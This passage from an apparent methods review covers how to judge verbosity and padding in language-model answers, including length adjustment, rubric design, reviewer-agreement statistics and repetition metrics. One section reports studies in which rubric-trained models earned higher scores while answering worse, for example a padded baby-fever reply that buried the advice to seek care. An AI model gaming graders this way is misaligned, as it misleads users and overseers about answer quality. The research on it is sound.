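That conclusion depends on only two models. If the wordier model's answers were worse but their length raised their scores enough to compensate, the averages would look the same. The other model's scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934 at nearly constant length, so quality can vary without length, but this doesn't rule out some credit for length.

Asking a model for answers of different lengths gives more direct evidence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave two models the same patient cases and asked for a concise but complete interpretation, an ordinary one or a detailed one. The median answer, written in Chinese, grew from 506 characters for the concise request to 1,905 for the detailed one with one model, and from 824 to 2,519 with the other. Scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by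 about 0.058 for every 1,000 additional characters. Zhao and colleagues point out that this increase reflects both length and content, because a model asked for detail adds facts as well as words.

They used the figure to adjust the scores of ten models:

adjusted score = score − 0.058 × (length − typical length) / 1,000

The typical length is the median for that kind of case. The adjustment did not change the models' ranking on cases built from real laboratory reports. On simpler cases, it lowered one model's score from 0.453 to 0.407, which moved that model out of second place.

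Adjusting scores for length can also remove credit for needed content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) scored 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm, using rubrics that clinicians had written or revised. The top-scoring model also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words against 320 for a typical model. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think the adjustment probably goes too far, because the clinicians asked for things that take up words, such as a crisis line or a safety plan.

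Length and score correlated at 0.43 among replies to the same conversation. Even among three replies from one model to the same conversation, the correlation was 0.26. Length had almost no correlation with avoiding harmful content or moralising, as with the criteria about what to avoid in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. But the typical model already met 94.5% of the criteria on harmful content and 98.2% of those on moralising, so longer replies had little room to do better or worse.

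### Easy points and missed essentials

When a rubric adds up points, easy points can make up for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this in a small model trained on medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to judge whether an answer gets the key decision right.

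After training, the model wrote four times as much. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that verbose text should not bury the advice to seek care.

Shorter answers didn't solve the problem. The researchers halved the maximum length during training, which made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. When they kept the wording of the criteria but put them into groups that counted only if the answer met every criterion in the group, the score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. A model did the scoring here too.

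The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming one more item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With the grouped criteria, naming an extra item no longer raised the score. Because each edit changed only one thing, these results are stronger evidence of what the rubric rewards than a correlation with length.

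Grouping can also change the result of the worked example. Suppose three of the nine inclusion criteria are essential and count only if the answer meets all three. The concise answer meets all three, so it keeps its 0.60, with the padding penalty at a weight of 1. If the padded answer misses one, it also loses credit for the other two and falls from 0.70 to 0.50. An answer that is long because it needs to be loses nothing under this rule.

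Adding up points didn't do the same damage on the writing tasks in the same study. The trained model did better than the untrained one on the separate criteria, and judges who saw no rubric preferred its answers. The researchers couldn't explain why.

Criteria that fit every question can encourage templates. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can satisfy "well-organized" on any question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. Late in training, their model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. On science questions, every answer hit the length limit, and the score from a stronger judge ended about 21.5 points below its peak.

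When two criteria mean nearly the same thing, one sentence can earn credit for both. Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half the criteria at each training step, which raised the scores the stronger judge gave on science questions late in training by 7.0 points. Leaving out similar criteria together raised those scores further.

A rubric for human reviewers can avoid both problems with criteria that are specific to the question and don't overlap. The physicians who wrote the criteria for Zhao and colleagues' clinical benchmark followed similar rules. Each criterion described one behaviour, no medical claim counted twice, and weights reflected clinical importance rather than expected text length.

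### A rubric for reviewers, step by step

The rubric below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Some steps have partial support from experiments, mostly with model judges.

1. Before reading any answers, describe the reader and list what they need. Mark the needs that an answer must meet to be useful as essential.
2. Credit a need only if the answer meets it with a specific, correct statement. List any false claims separately.
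3. Strike out every passage that the reader could do without.
4. Among the struck passages, mark those that repeat a point.
5. Read about ten answers by the same model to different questions. Mark passages that would fit another question unchanged, and note any wording or layout that recurs.
6. Give each answer an overall score.

A reviewer who lists the reader's needs only after reading a polished answer may list what the answer contains instead. The closest experimental support comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, which regraded answers to twelve of its exam questions with less guidance. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the judges. Reliability was 0.880 when judges had the full rubric and 0.888 when they had only the official answer. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

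A request for advice has no official answer, and a list of needs is the nearest substitute. The experiment didn't test when to write the list, so writing it before reading the model's answer remains a proposal.

Criteria that don't reward padding give credit for specific, correct points. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a model grader gave credit that all three stronger judges refused. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer implied but didn't state or support. In the other 29.4%, the answer covered only a related idea or the general topic.

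Human reviewers may make these mistakes less often, but each criterion should still contain one requirement and spell out the statement that earns credit. "Says that bread goes stale faster in the fridge" is better than "discusses the fridge", which a reviewer could credit for almost any mention.

False claims need a separate list because they can do more harm than missing points. In this rubric, a false claim that could hurt the reader sets the overall score to 0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a similar rule, a failure clause that cancels the credit for a whole group of criteria. Removing those clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, but scores also varied by a few points between training runs, so this is weak evidence that the clauses help.

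**Deletions.** After striking out passages, the reviewer rereads the rest and restores anything the reader would miss. This protects needed detail, because an answer loses credit only for words the reviewer has identified as unnecessary. The copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study often marked overlapping passages, but they were labelling faults rather than testing what a reader could do without, so the deletion test is another proposal.

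Reviewers can strike out a passage because it repeats an earlier point, but they don't make a second deduction for the repetition. Otherwise, an answer would lose points twice for a closing summary, once for padding and once for repetition. A repeated warning that protects the reader stays in, with no deduction. Reviewers also mark the earlier statement so that they have to compare it with the repeat. This may help them catch points repeated in new words, but it is also untested.

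**Several answers together.** Yang and colleagues' observations support looking for templates, but they didn't test whether people can find them by reading several answers together. If a pattern appears in about a fifth of the model's answers, a reviewer who reads ten has a better than even chance of seeing it at least twice.

Reviewers can identify "Great question!" in answer B and "Every household has its own habits" in answer D as padding by asking which text would also fit another question. They can't identify the label "Pro tip" in answer C this way, because the advice after it changes with the question, so they also have to note recurring labels and layouts. These notes describe the model and don't lower the score of any single answer, since a fixed layout may help readers.

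Giving the overall score last keeps an early verdict from influencing what the reviewer marks. But the rubric can still influence the score. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, reviewers gave overall scores that followed the errors they had just checked for.

The overall score shouldn't be a sum of the others either. In *DistressBench*, clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, on average, and that those they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed about which replies to send. If a reviewer's overall score conflicts with the separate scores, a sentence explaining why may reveal a need that the list left out. Putting the overall score last is also a proposal.

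### Scale anchors and two scored answers

Anchors are short descriptions of what each number on a scale means. On Mahmoud and colleagues' conciseness scale, a 4 meant "some unnecessary content or repetition" and a 7 meant that every sentence was necessary. Reviewers may disagree about how much "some" is, so the proposed scale uses shares of the text where possible.

| Score | Coverage | Economy | Overall |
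|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Misses an essential need | More than half the words struck out | Leaves the reader no better off, or worse off |
| 1 | Meets the essential needs and fewer than half of the others | From a fifth to half struck out | Gives the reader a start, but they must look elsewhere |
| 2 | Meets the essential needs and at least half of the others, but not all | Less than a fifth struck out | Gives the reader most of what they need without much effort |
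| 3 | Meets every need | Nothing struck out | Gives the reader all they need, with nothing to skip |

The thresholds are starting points for a trial, not values from an experiment. Economy has its own score so that an answer can't use extra content to offset padding, or brevity to offset missing content.

For the bread question, suppose the reader is at home with an ordinary loaf. The essential needs are where to keep the loaf and what to do with bread they won't finish in time. The other needs are what to wrap it in, how long it lasts, how to rescue a stale loaf and when to throw bread away. Here is how a reviewer might score answers A and B.

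| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential needs met | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Other needs met | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Coverage** | **2** | **1** |
| Words struck out | 0 of 89 | 55 of 89 |
| Struck words that repeat a point | 0 | 35 |
| **Economy** | **3** | **0** |
| **Overall** | **2** | **1** |

A checklist of what each answer includes would also have ranked A above B, since A meets five needs and B meets two. But it would have given B the same score as its 16-word version, which meets the same two needs. On the economy scale, B scores 0 and the short version scores 3.

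The scores depend on the reader. For someone who only wants to know whether bread belongs in the fridge, everything after A's first sentence is unnecessary. A reviewer would strike out 71 of A's 89 words, and A's economy score would fall from 3 to 0.

Reviewers can also disagree about A's coverage. A explains how to revive a hard loaf that "has no mould", which hints that a mouldy loaf should be treated differently, but it never tells the reader to throw a mouldy loaf away. Under the rule about specific statements, A gets no credit for that need. A more generous reviewer would credit the hint and give A a 3 for coverage.

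## Agreement between reviewers

Reviewers who apply the same rubric can still reach different scores. They might disagree, for example, about how well an answer covers the question. If this happens often, an answer's score depends heavily on who read it. A team can check how often it happens by having two or more reviewers score the same answers separately and comparing the results. The comparison has to allow for chance, because even reviewers who label at random will agree some of the time.

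### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 answers contains padding. Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same label from both:

raw agreement = (both yes + both no) / all answers

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, report that almost all experts consider this the most flawed measure, because it doesn't remove agreement by chance. Two reviewers who tossed coins would agree on about half the answers. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this with the formula

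(A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the reviewers always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that. Experts disagree about how to calculate C, and the two statistics below do it differently.

**Cohen's kappa.** If the reviewers say yes to shares p₁ and p₂ of the answers, then

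C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This is how often they would agree if each kept their usual rate of saying yes but handed out the labels at random.

**Gwet's AC1.** If p is the average of p₁ and p₂, then

C = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on only some of the answers. When they guess, they choose yes or no at random, so they agree half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guessed answers as 4p(1 − p), and C is half of that. The estimate is highest when yes and no are equally common, and it falls to zero when every label is the same.

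### The effect of prevalence

The two statistics can differ widely when one label is much more common than the other. In both columns below, the reviewers agree on 74 of 100 answers.

| | Most answers labelled as padded | Half the answers labelled as padded |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 70 | 37 |
| Both say no | 4 | 37 |
| Only the first says yes | 13 | 13 |
| Only the second says yes | 13 | 13 |
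| Raw agreement | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **Kappa** | **0.08** | **0.48** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| **AC1** | **0.64** | **0.48** |

In the first column, each reviewer says yes to 83 answers. Two people who said yes that often at random would agree 72% of the time, so kappa is close to zero when the reviewers agree on 74%. Chance agreement under AC1 is only 28%, so the same 74% produces a respectable score. High-reward answers are often padded, so a team that reviews them is likely to get results like those in the first column. The calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* show an evident effect on kappa once prevalence passes 60%.

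Kappa is also unstable in the first column. If the reviewers had agreed that four more answers were unpadded, giving 8 joint noes and 22 splits, kappa would have risen from 0.08 to 0.29, but AC1 only from 0.64 to 0.68.

Gwet objects that kappa's formula treats every label as if the reviewer had assigned it at random, which is not how people label answers they have read. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents this objection and a reply by Kraemer and colleagues, who note that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the subjects are all much alike. On this view, a kappa of 0.08 reflects a real problem with the labels. The reviewers say most answers are padded, and when one says an answer is not, the other agrees only 24% of the time, so their labels are of little use for picking out the few answers without padding.

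AC1 has the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated reviewers who have a 10% chance of getting each label wrong, and reviewers who ignore the texts and say yes at a fixed rate. The table shows the formulas' results for a pair of reviewers of each kind. The first two rows match those simulations closely, and the third applies the formulas to a more extreme case.

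| Answers with padding | Careful reviewers: raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Guessing reviewers: raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 68% | 0 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 |

The careful reviewers' kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.25 even though they are equally accurate in every row, so good reviewers can have a low kappa. The guessing reviewers' kappa is correctly zero throughout, but their AC1 rises to 0.90, above that of the careful reviewers, so people can have a high AC1 without having read the answers.

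Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting it with each label's raw agreement and prevalence. For a padding label, printing the four counts from the first table also helps, since readers can calculate both statistics from them.

Verbal grades such as "fair" and "substantial" add little. The usual set comes from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that they acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying those grades to AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values.

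### Scales and sets of labels

Plain kappa gives no credit for near misses. On a scale from 0 to 3, it treats a 2 and a 3 as no closer than a 0 and a 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit, most often with quadratic weights:

credit = 1 − (difference between the scores / largest possible difference)²

Scores one point apart on that scale get a credit of 0.89, scores two points apart get 0.56, and scores three points apart get 0. In the general formula, A becomes the reviewers' average credit, and C becomes the average credit they would get if someone shuffled each reviewer's scores among the answers. *PrivDev* (2026), which deals with labels for data types in software, applies the same weights to AC1 to produce AC2.

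Suppose one reviewer gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and a stricter colleague always scores one point lower. They never give the same answer the same score, so plain kappa is −0.29, but weighted kappa is 0.57 because they put the answers in the same order. Weighted kappa suits a team that wants to rank answers. A team that rejects every answer below 2 also needs to know that one reviewer is stricter, which a single figure doesn't show.

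Reviewers who label faults may give one answer several labels. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this by comparing whole sets of labels. It divides the average distance between the sets that different reviewers gave to the same answer by the average distance between sets drawn from the whole collection, then subtracts the result from 1. The team has to choose how to measure distance, and MASI is a common choice. MASI divides the number of labels two sets share by the number of distinct labels across both. It multiplies the result by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they only partly overlap, then subtracts the product from 1 to get the distance.

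For example, one reviewer labels an answer "padding" and "vagueness", and another labels it only "padding". They share one of the two labels used, so their similarity is 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.33. If the second reviewer had chosen "padding" and "repetition", they would share one of three, and their similarity would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11.

A long list of possible labels can also inflate agreement. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody used. Over the whole list, raw agreement was 0.91 and AC1 was 0.90. Over the 11 types that someone used, raw agreement was 0.76 and AC1 was 0.65. A kappa-type statistic was 0.23 in both cases. A form with twenty rare faults will therefore make reviewers look more consistent than a form with five common ones.

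### The copy-editors' results

The copy-editors who marked faults for Shaib and colleagues had 45 news articles and 10 question-answering passages in common. Shaib and colleagues measured how well the copy-editors agreed on where the faults were, whether a text was slop, and which faults it contained.

The overlap between marked passages ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across pairs and was highest for the first and second copy-editors. These figures may somewhat overstate agreement, because the calculation treats a text that neither person marked as a perfect match, and the researchers ran it separately on each paragraph of the articles. Unmarked paragraphs would raise the score most for the first two copy-editors, who averaged 5.9 and 3.7 marked passages per article, compared with 12.6 for the third.

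Agreement on whether a text was slop was close to chance. Kappa was −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01 for the three pairs of copy-editors, and AC1 was 0.07, 0.21 and 0.16. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa is low because few texts were slop, but the copy-editors labelled 36% of texts as slop on average, which is not extreme. At that rate, the AC1 values imply that the pairs agreed on roughly 50% to 57% of texts. Two people who each labelled 36% of texts as slop at random would agree on 54%, so prevalence does not explain the low agreement. Agreement was somewhat better on news alone, where AC1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

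The results for individual faults look better, at least by AC1.

| Fault | Prevalence | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 32.7% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Density | 49.1% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 50.9% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 69.1% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 70.9% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure | 74.5% | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 above 0.5 as dependable, which favours density over tone and structure. But AC1 falls steadily as prevalence rises, while kappa is between 0.11 and 0.18 for every fault except tone. Prevalence seems to mean the share of texts in which at least one copy-editor marked the fault, so all three mostly left rare faults unmarked. Much of density's apparent advantage over structure may come from these unmarked texts.

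The first two copy-editors had an AC1 of 0.94 for density, but almost all of their agreement came from texts in which neither marked it. At least one of them marked density in only four of the 55 shared texts (7.3%). The published figures fit if both marked it in one of those texts and only one of them did in the other three. Their AC1 values for density with the third copy-editor were 0.23 and 0.30.

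The figures for structure and tone are also inconsistent. A prevalence of 74.5% for structure means 41 of the 55 texts, but a separate table for news gives 52.3%, or about 24 of 45 articles. The remaining 17 texts would have to be among the other 10 passages, which is impossible. The tone figures don't add up either, and AC1 for structure is 0.51 in the news table instead of 0.15. These results are therefore weak evidence that repetition and templates are harder to judge than density.

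Krippendorff's alpha with MASI was 0.37 for faults of both information utility and style, and 0.44 for faults of information quality. The copy-editors tended to choose some of the same labels but seldom the same full set.

### Sources of disagreement

In the pilot, five copy-editors marked the same ten articles and ten passages, then met to compare their work. They disagreed mostly about terms and marking strategy, and less often about which text was at fault. "Fluency", for example, can mean either correct grammar or natural-sounding language. A clearer definition or examples of what a label does and doesn't cover can fix that kind of disagreement.

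The copy-editors differed in marking strategy, meaning how much they marked. Some labelled only the most obvious faults, and others labelled every fault they saw. The written guide asked for the most significant issues, and the copy-editors had three rounds of guided discussion, but the third still marked more than three times as many passages per article as the second. Two reviewers can therefore have the same opinion of a text and fill in very different forms. The deletion test in the proposed rubric leaves reviewers less choice about how much to mark, because they must mark every passage the reader could do without.

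Shaib and colleagues suggest that the copy-editors agreed more about news because expectations depend on a text's purpose. A search query of a few words gives little sign of what the reader wanted, which is another reason to describe the reader on the form.

Some disagreement between reviewers comes from differences in taste. When the copy-editors discussed why the third differed from the others, they attributed it to editing style. No definition will make a reviewer who likes spare prose agree with one who likes fuller explanations, and trying to make them agree may be a mistake if the project aims to serve many kinds of reader.

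De Langis and colleagues point out that people may disagree in preference tasks because they hold different opinions, lack confidence or do uneven work. An agreement statistic can't separate these causes, but the researchers propose that records of what people read could help to do so.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Two datasets from NVIDIA show how a project can raise agreement between reviewers, and how hard it is to tell why it rose. For the first, *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) recruited about 200 people through a contractor. Reviewers had to pass a test on 35 sample answers. They scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

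The verbosity scale ran from "succinct" to "verbose" relative to the question, so a short explanation could count as verbose if the user had asked for a yes or no. But the top score applied whether the length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Answers A and B about bread are equally long and reply to the same question, so they would probably get the same score, although one is dense and the other is mostly padding.

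The guidelines dealt with redundancy under coherence instead, defining a coherent answer as one with no redundant or repeated information. But the descriptions of the five coherence scores mentioned contradictions, clarity and flow, not repetition. An answer that made one point three times in clear prose would violate the definition and still fit the description of a 4, so two careful reviewers could score it differently depending on which part of the guidelines they followed.

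*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset, kept the wording about length and added a tick box for repetitions under coherence. One of its examples gives the answer "No" a verbosity score of 0 and an eight-word sentence with the same meaning a score of 2. About 1,000 people took part, and at least three scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it.

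The table shows agreement at three stages, measured by weighted kappa.

| Attribute | At first | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |

Coherence has the lowest agreement figure at first, perhaps partly because most answers scored near the top of the scale, which made chance agreement high. The average coherence score in the final dataset was 3.64 out of 4.

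Agreement on verbosity rose most between the first two stages, when several things changed at once. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, though the paper's two examples concern coherence and helpfulness, not verbosity. The contractor removed scores from reviewers it considered untrustworthy and from those who consistently disagreed with others. Where five people had scored an answer, only the scores from the three who agreed most stayed in the data.

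Keeping only the three reviewers who agree most raises agreement even if nobody judges any better. If five reviewers answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always get the same result, so keeping those three would produce perfect agreement on every answer and a kappa of 1. The effect in HelpSteer2 must have been much smaller, because the scale had five points and only disputed answers went to five people. Still, the rise from 0.342 to 0.536 can't be credited to clearer guidelines alone.

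In the final filtering, the team dropped any pair of answers where reviewers still differed by more than two points on helpfulness, which removed about 10% of the samples. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness but only 0.012 for verbosity, as expected from a filter based on helpfulness. Over the whole project, about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset.

Wang and colleagues also report that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and they conclude that verbosity influenced the reviewers less. But the fall can't be attributed to the guidelines, because the answers in the two datasets came from different models and responded to different questions, and the HelpSteer2 answers were three times as long on average.

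The correlation could have dropped even if reviewers' tastes had stayed the same. Suppose people find answers of medium verbosity, a score of 2, the most helpful. The average verbosity in HelpSteer was 1.53, so many answers would have been too short, and slightly longer ones would have tended to be more helpful. The average in HelpSteer2 was 2.00, so roughly as many answers would have been too long as too short. The two effects would then cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero.

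### When filtering removes a real difference

The discarded scores may have been mistakes or honest opinions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Diverging Preferences* by restoring the disagreements that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out. Reviewers had opposing preferences in 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw at most a slight difference. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four reviewers each, the figure was about 39%.

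Three of the researchers then examined samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, with more than one allowed per pair. Verbosity was a cause in 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample and 38% of the MultiPref sample, more than any other. Errors in the answers were a cause in 24% and 14%. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and either answer could suit some readers.

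Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than reviewers' mistakes. The evidence only partly supports this, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the examples. A reviewer who enjoys detail and one who failed to notice that the detail was repetitive would both choose the longer answer, so the researchers couldn't tell from the example which had happened. They agreed fairly well about the causes, with an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, but they could still have been wrong.

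If much of the disagreement is a matter of taste, filtering for agreement distorts the result. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the detailed answer to a question and 30% prefer the short one. Three randomly chosen reviewers will all choose the detailed answer 34.3% of the time and all choose the short one 2.7% of the time. If a project keeps only unanimous verdicts, the detailed answer will win 93% of them and the short one only 7%, even though no reviewer made a mistake. Majority voting distorts the result less, with the detailed answer winning 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when reviewers were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every reviewer's vote.

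Removing reviewers who often disagree with the rest carries a similar risk. A reviewer who clicks at random will often disagree with the others, but so will the only one who checks whether a closing summary adds anything. The crowdworkers in Narayanan's data agreed well with each other but hardly at all with the experts. Filtering by consensus would have kept them and removed anyone who judged as the experts did.

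When reviewers disagree, a team can look for the cause before it deletes any scores. It can have reviewers score some of the same answers again a few weeks later, without telling them that the answers are repeats. A reviewer who reverses many verdicts is probably careless or unsure, while a consistent difference from colleagues suggests different taste or a different reading of the rubric. The team can also show two reviewers the passages each other marked. If one replies "I missed that", that reviewer's original score was an error. If both noticed a repeated sentence and one still thinks the reader needs it, the rubric may not describe the reader well enough. If they still disagree after the rubric describes the reader clearly, both scores belong in the data.

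### Agreement on the wrong thing

Even real agreement doesn't show that a rubric is valid, meaning that it measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, notes that all the reviewers of an item may agree and all be wrong. This could easily happen in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment, where padding raised the scores of referee reports. Reviewers who share a bias toward padded reports will agree partly because of it.

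Reviewers can agree perfectly and still mislabel answers. Suppose a rubric calls an answer verbose if it has more than 80 words. Two reviewers who count correctly will give every answer the same label, so raw agreement, kappa and AC1 will all be 1. But they will call both A and B verbose, although the reader at home could use everything in A and skip most of B. They will also pass answer D, which has 51 words and no useful points.

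A team that keeps revising its rubric to raise agreement could unintentionally replace judgments about what a reader needs with counts. Reviewers argue less over counts, so each replacement will look like progress. Agreement statistics can't show the mistake, because they only compare reviewers with each other.

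## Automatic length and repetition metrics compared with human review

A program that counts words or repeated phrases gives the same result every time and can process far more answers than a team could read. Comparing its results with careful human judgments shows whether the counts track anything that matters to readers.

### Five metrics on one passage

Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom and receives this invented answer:

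> Never mix bleach with vinegar, because the fumes are toxic. Scrub the bath with bleach and rinse it well. On another day, wipe the shower with vinegar. Never mix bleach with vinegar. A spotless bathroom feels wonderful. It is lovely when everything shines.

The second warning is useful to readers who skip ahead. The last two sentences are padding, and they make the same point in different words.

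The simplest metric is the word count, which is 43.

The share of repeated word sequences measures how often a text repeats its own phrasing. A program takes every run of three consecutive words, ignoring punctuation, and counts the runs that have already appeared. Three of the 41 runs in this passage are repeats ("never mix bleach", "mix bleach with" and "bleach with vinegar"), so the share is 7.3%.

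The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression. Programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. Because gzip works on characters and is hard to follow by hand, this calculation simply replaces any repeated run of five or more words with one marker. The second warning goes from five words to one marker, which shortens the passage from 43 units to 39 and gives a ratio of 43/39 = 1.10.

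A program can apply the same rule to parts of speech. "Scrub the bath with bleach" and "wipe the shower with vinegar" have the same pattern: verb, article, noun, preposition, noun. The two warnings share another five-word pattern. Replacing both repeats with markers reduces 43 units to 35, a ratio of 1.23.

Idea density estimates how many statements a text makes per word. In their work on slop, Shaib and colleagues calculate it by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusting for some common combinations, and dividing by the number of words. Without the adjustments, 24 of the passage's 43 words count, giving a density of 0.56.

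The table shows what happens to each metric when an editor deletes either the padding or the useful warning.

| Metric | Full passage | Without the two padded sentences | Without the second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 43 | 32 | 38 |
| Repeated three-word runs | 7.3% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Compression ratio, words | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Compression ratio, parts of speech | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
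| Idea density | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Deleting the padding improves the passage but worsens every metric except word count. All three repetition metrics improve without the useful warning, even though the passage is worse. A developer who trained a model to reduce repeated phrases could end up with answers that leave out the warning and keep the pleasantries.

Word matching misses the repetition in the last two sentences because they have no words in common. A program that compared meanings might catch it, but it would also flag the second warning because that warning repeats the first one exactly.

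Idea density fails for a different reason. The padded sentences contain 7 idea words out of 11, a higher share than in the instructions, because short descriptive sentences consist mostly of verbs and adjectives. The metric also can't detect repetition, since repeating the whole passage would double both the ideas and the words, leaving the density unchanged.

Shaib and colleagues also estimate density from token entropy, which measures how hard each token is for a language model to predict. They treat a high average as a sign of low density. Hu and colleagues, who split preference into desirability and information, treat higher entropy as a sign of more information. The first measure is an average per token and the second covers the whole answer, but a reviewer given an "entropy score" would still need to know whether a high score indicates low density or more information.

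### Patterns across many answers

A program can measure word count, repeated word runs and idea density from a single answer. It can also calculate a compression ratio for one answer, but a short text gives the compressor little to match. Finding a template requires a set of answers.

To find templates, Shaib and colleagues first ran software that labels every word in a collection with one of 36 parts of speech. They then searched for the 100 most frequent runs of a given length. In the film-review summaries, even the rarest of these occurred four times. They calculated three figures from the results:

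- The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- Templates per word is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words.
- The compression ratio for parts of speech is the gzip ratio after joining all the labelled texts together.

The table gives their results for 500 texts of each kind, where a template is a sequence of six parts of speech. The model figures are the lowest and highest among nine models from 2023 and 2024.

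| | Film reviews | News | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template rate, human-written summaries | 46.4% | 36.0% | 83.3% |
| Template rate, models | 89.2–99.6% | 83.2–97.4% | 67.0–99.7% |
| Templates per 100 words, human-written | 4.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Templates per 100 words, models | 4.1–15.1 | 2.4–4.2 | 1.1–5.2 |
| Compression ratio, human-written | 5.31 | 5.33 | 5.63 |
| Compression ratio, models | 6.11–6.87 | 5.59–6.65 | 6.10–7.82 |

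Models have a much higher template rate than people, partly because their texts are longer and so have more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o used at least one template in 98.2% of its film summaries, more than twice the human rate, but it used 4.1 templates per 100 words, compared with 4.0 for human writers. In news, every model used more templates per word than people, while in medical summaries seven of the nine models used fewer.

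The compression ratio gives the opposite result for medical summaries, where every model's text was more repetitive than the human-written text. Two reasonable metrics of formulaic writing can therefore give conflicting results for the same texts, so a team should decide which one it needs before looking at the results.

Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words had little effect on the template rate. For OLMo-7B, the rate for film summaries stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. Larger models were no less formulaic, with a rate of 93.0% for the smallest Llama-2 model and 99.3% for the largest.

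Templates can also come from pretraining. Shaib and colleagues found about 75% of OLMo's templates in a sample of its pretraining data, compared with 34% of other sequences of the same length. The model had learned them by the earliest saved checkpoint. A team that finds a template in high-reward answers should check whether the same model used it before reward training. If it did, reward training didn't create the pattern, though it may have made it more common.

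### Software and the copy-editors' verdicts

In their work on slop, Shaib and colleagues tested whether software could reproduce the copy-editors' overall verdicts. Five faults had predicted a verdict on news articles, but three of them, including problems with relevance and coherence, had no reliable metric. For the rest, the researchers used metrics like those above, along with counts of rare words, punctuation and sentence structure.

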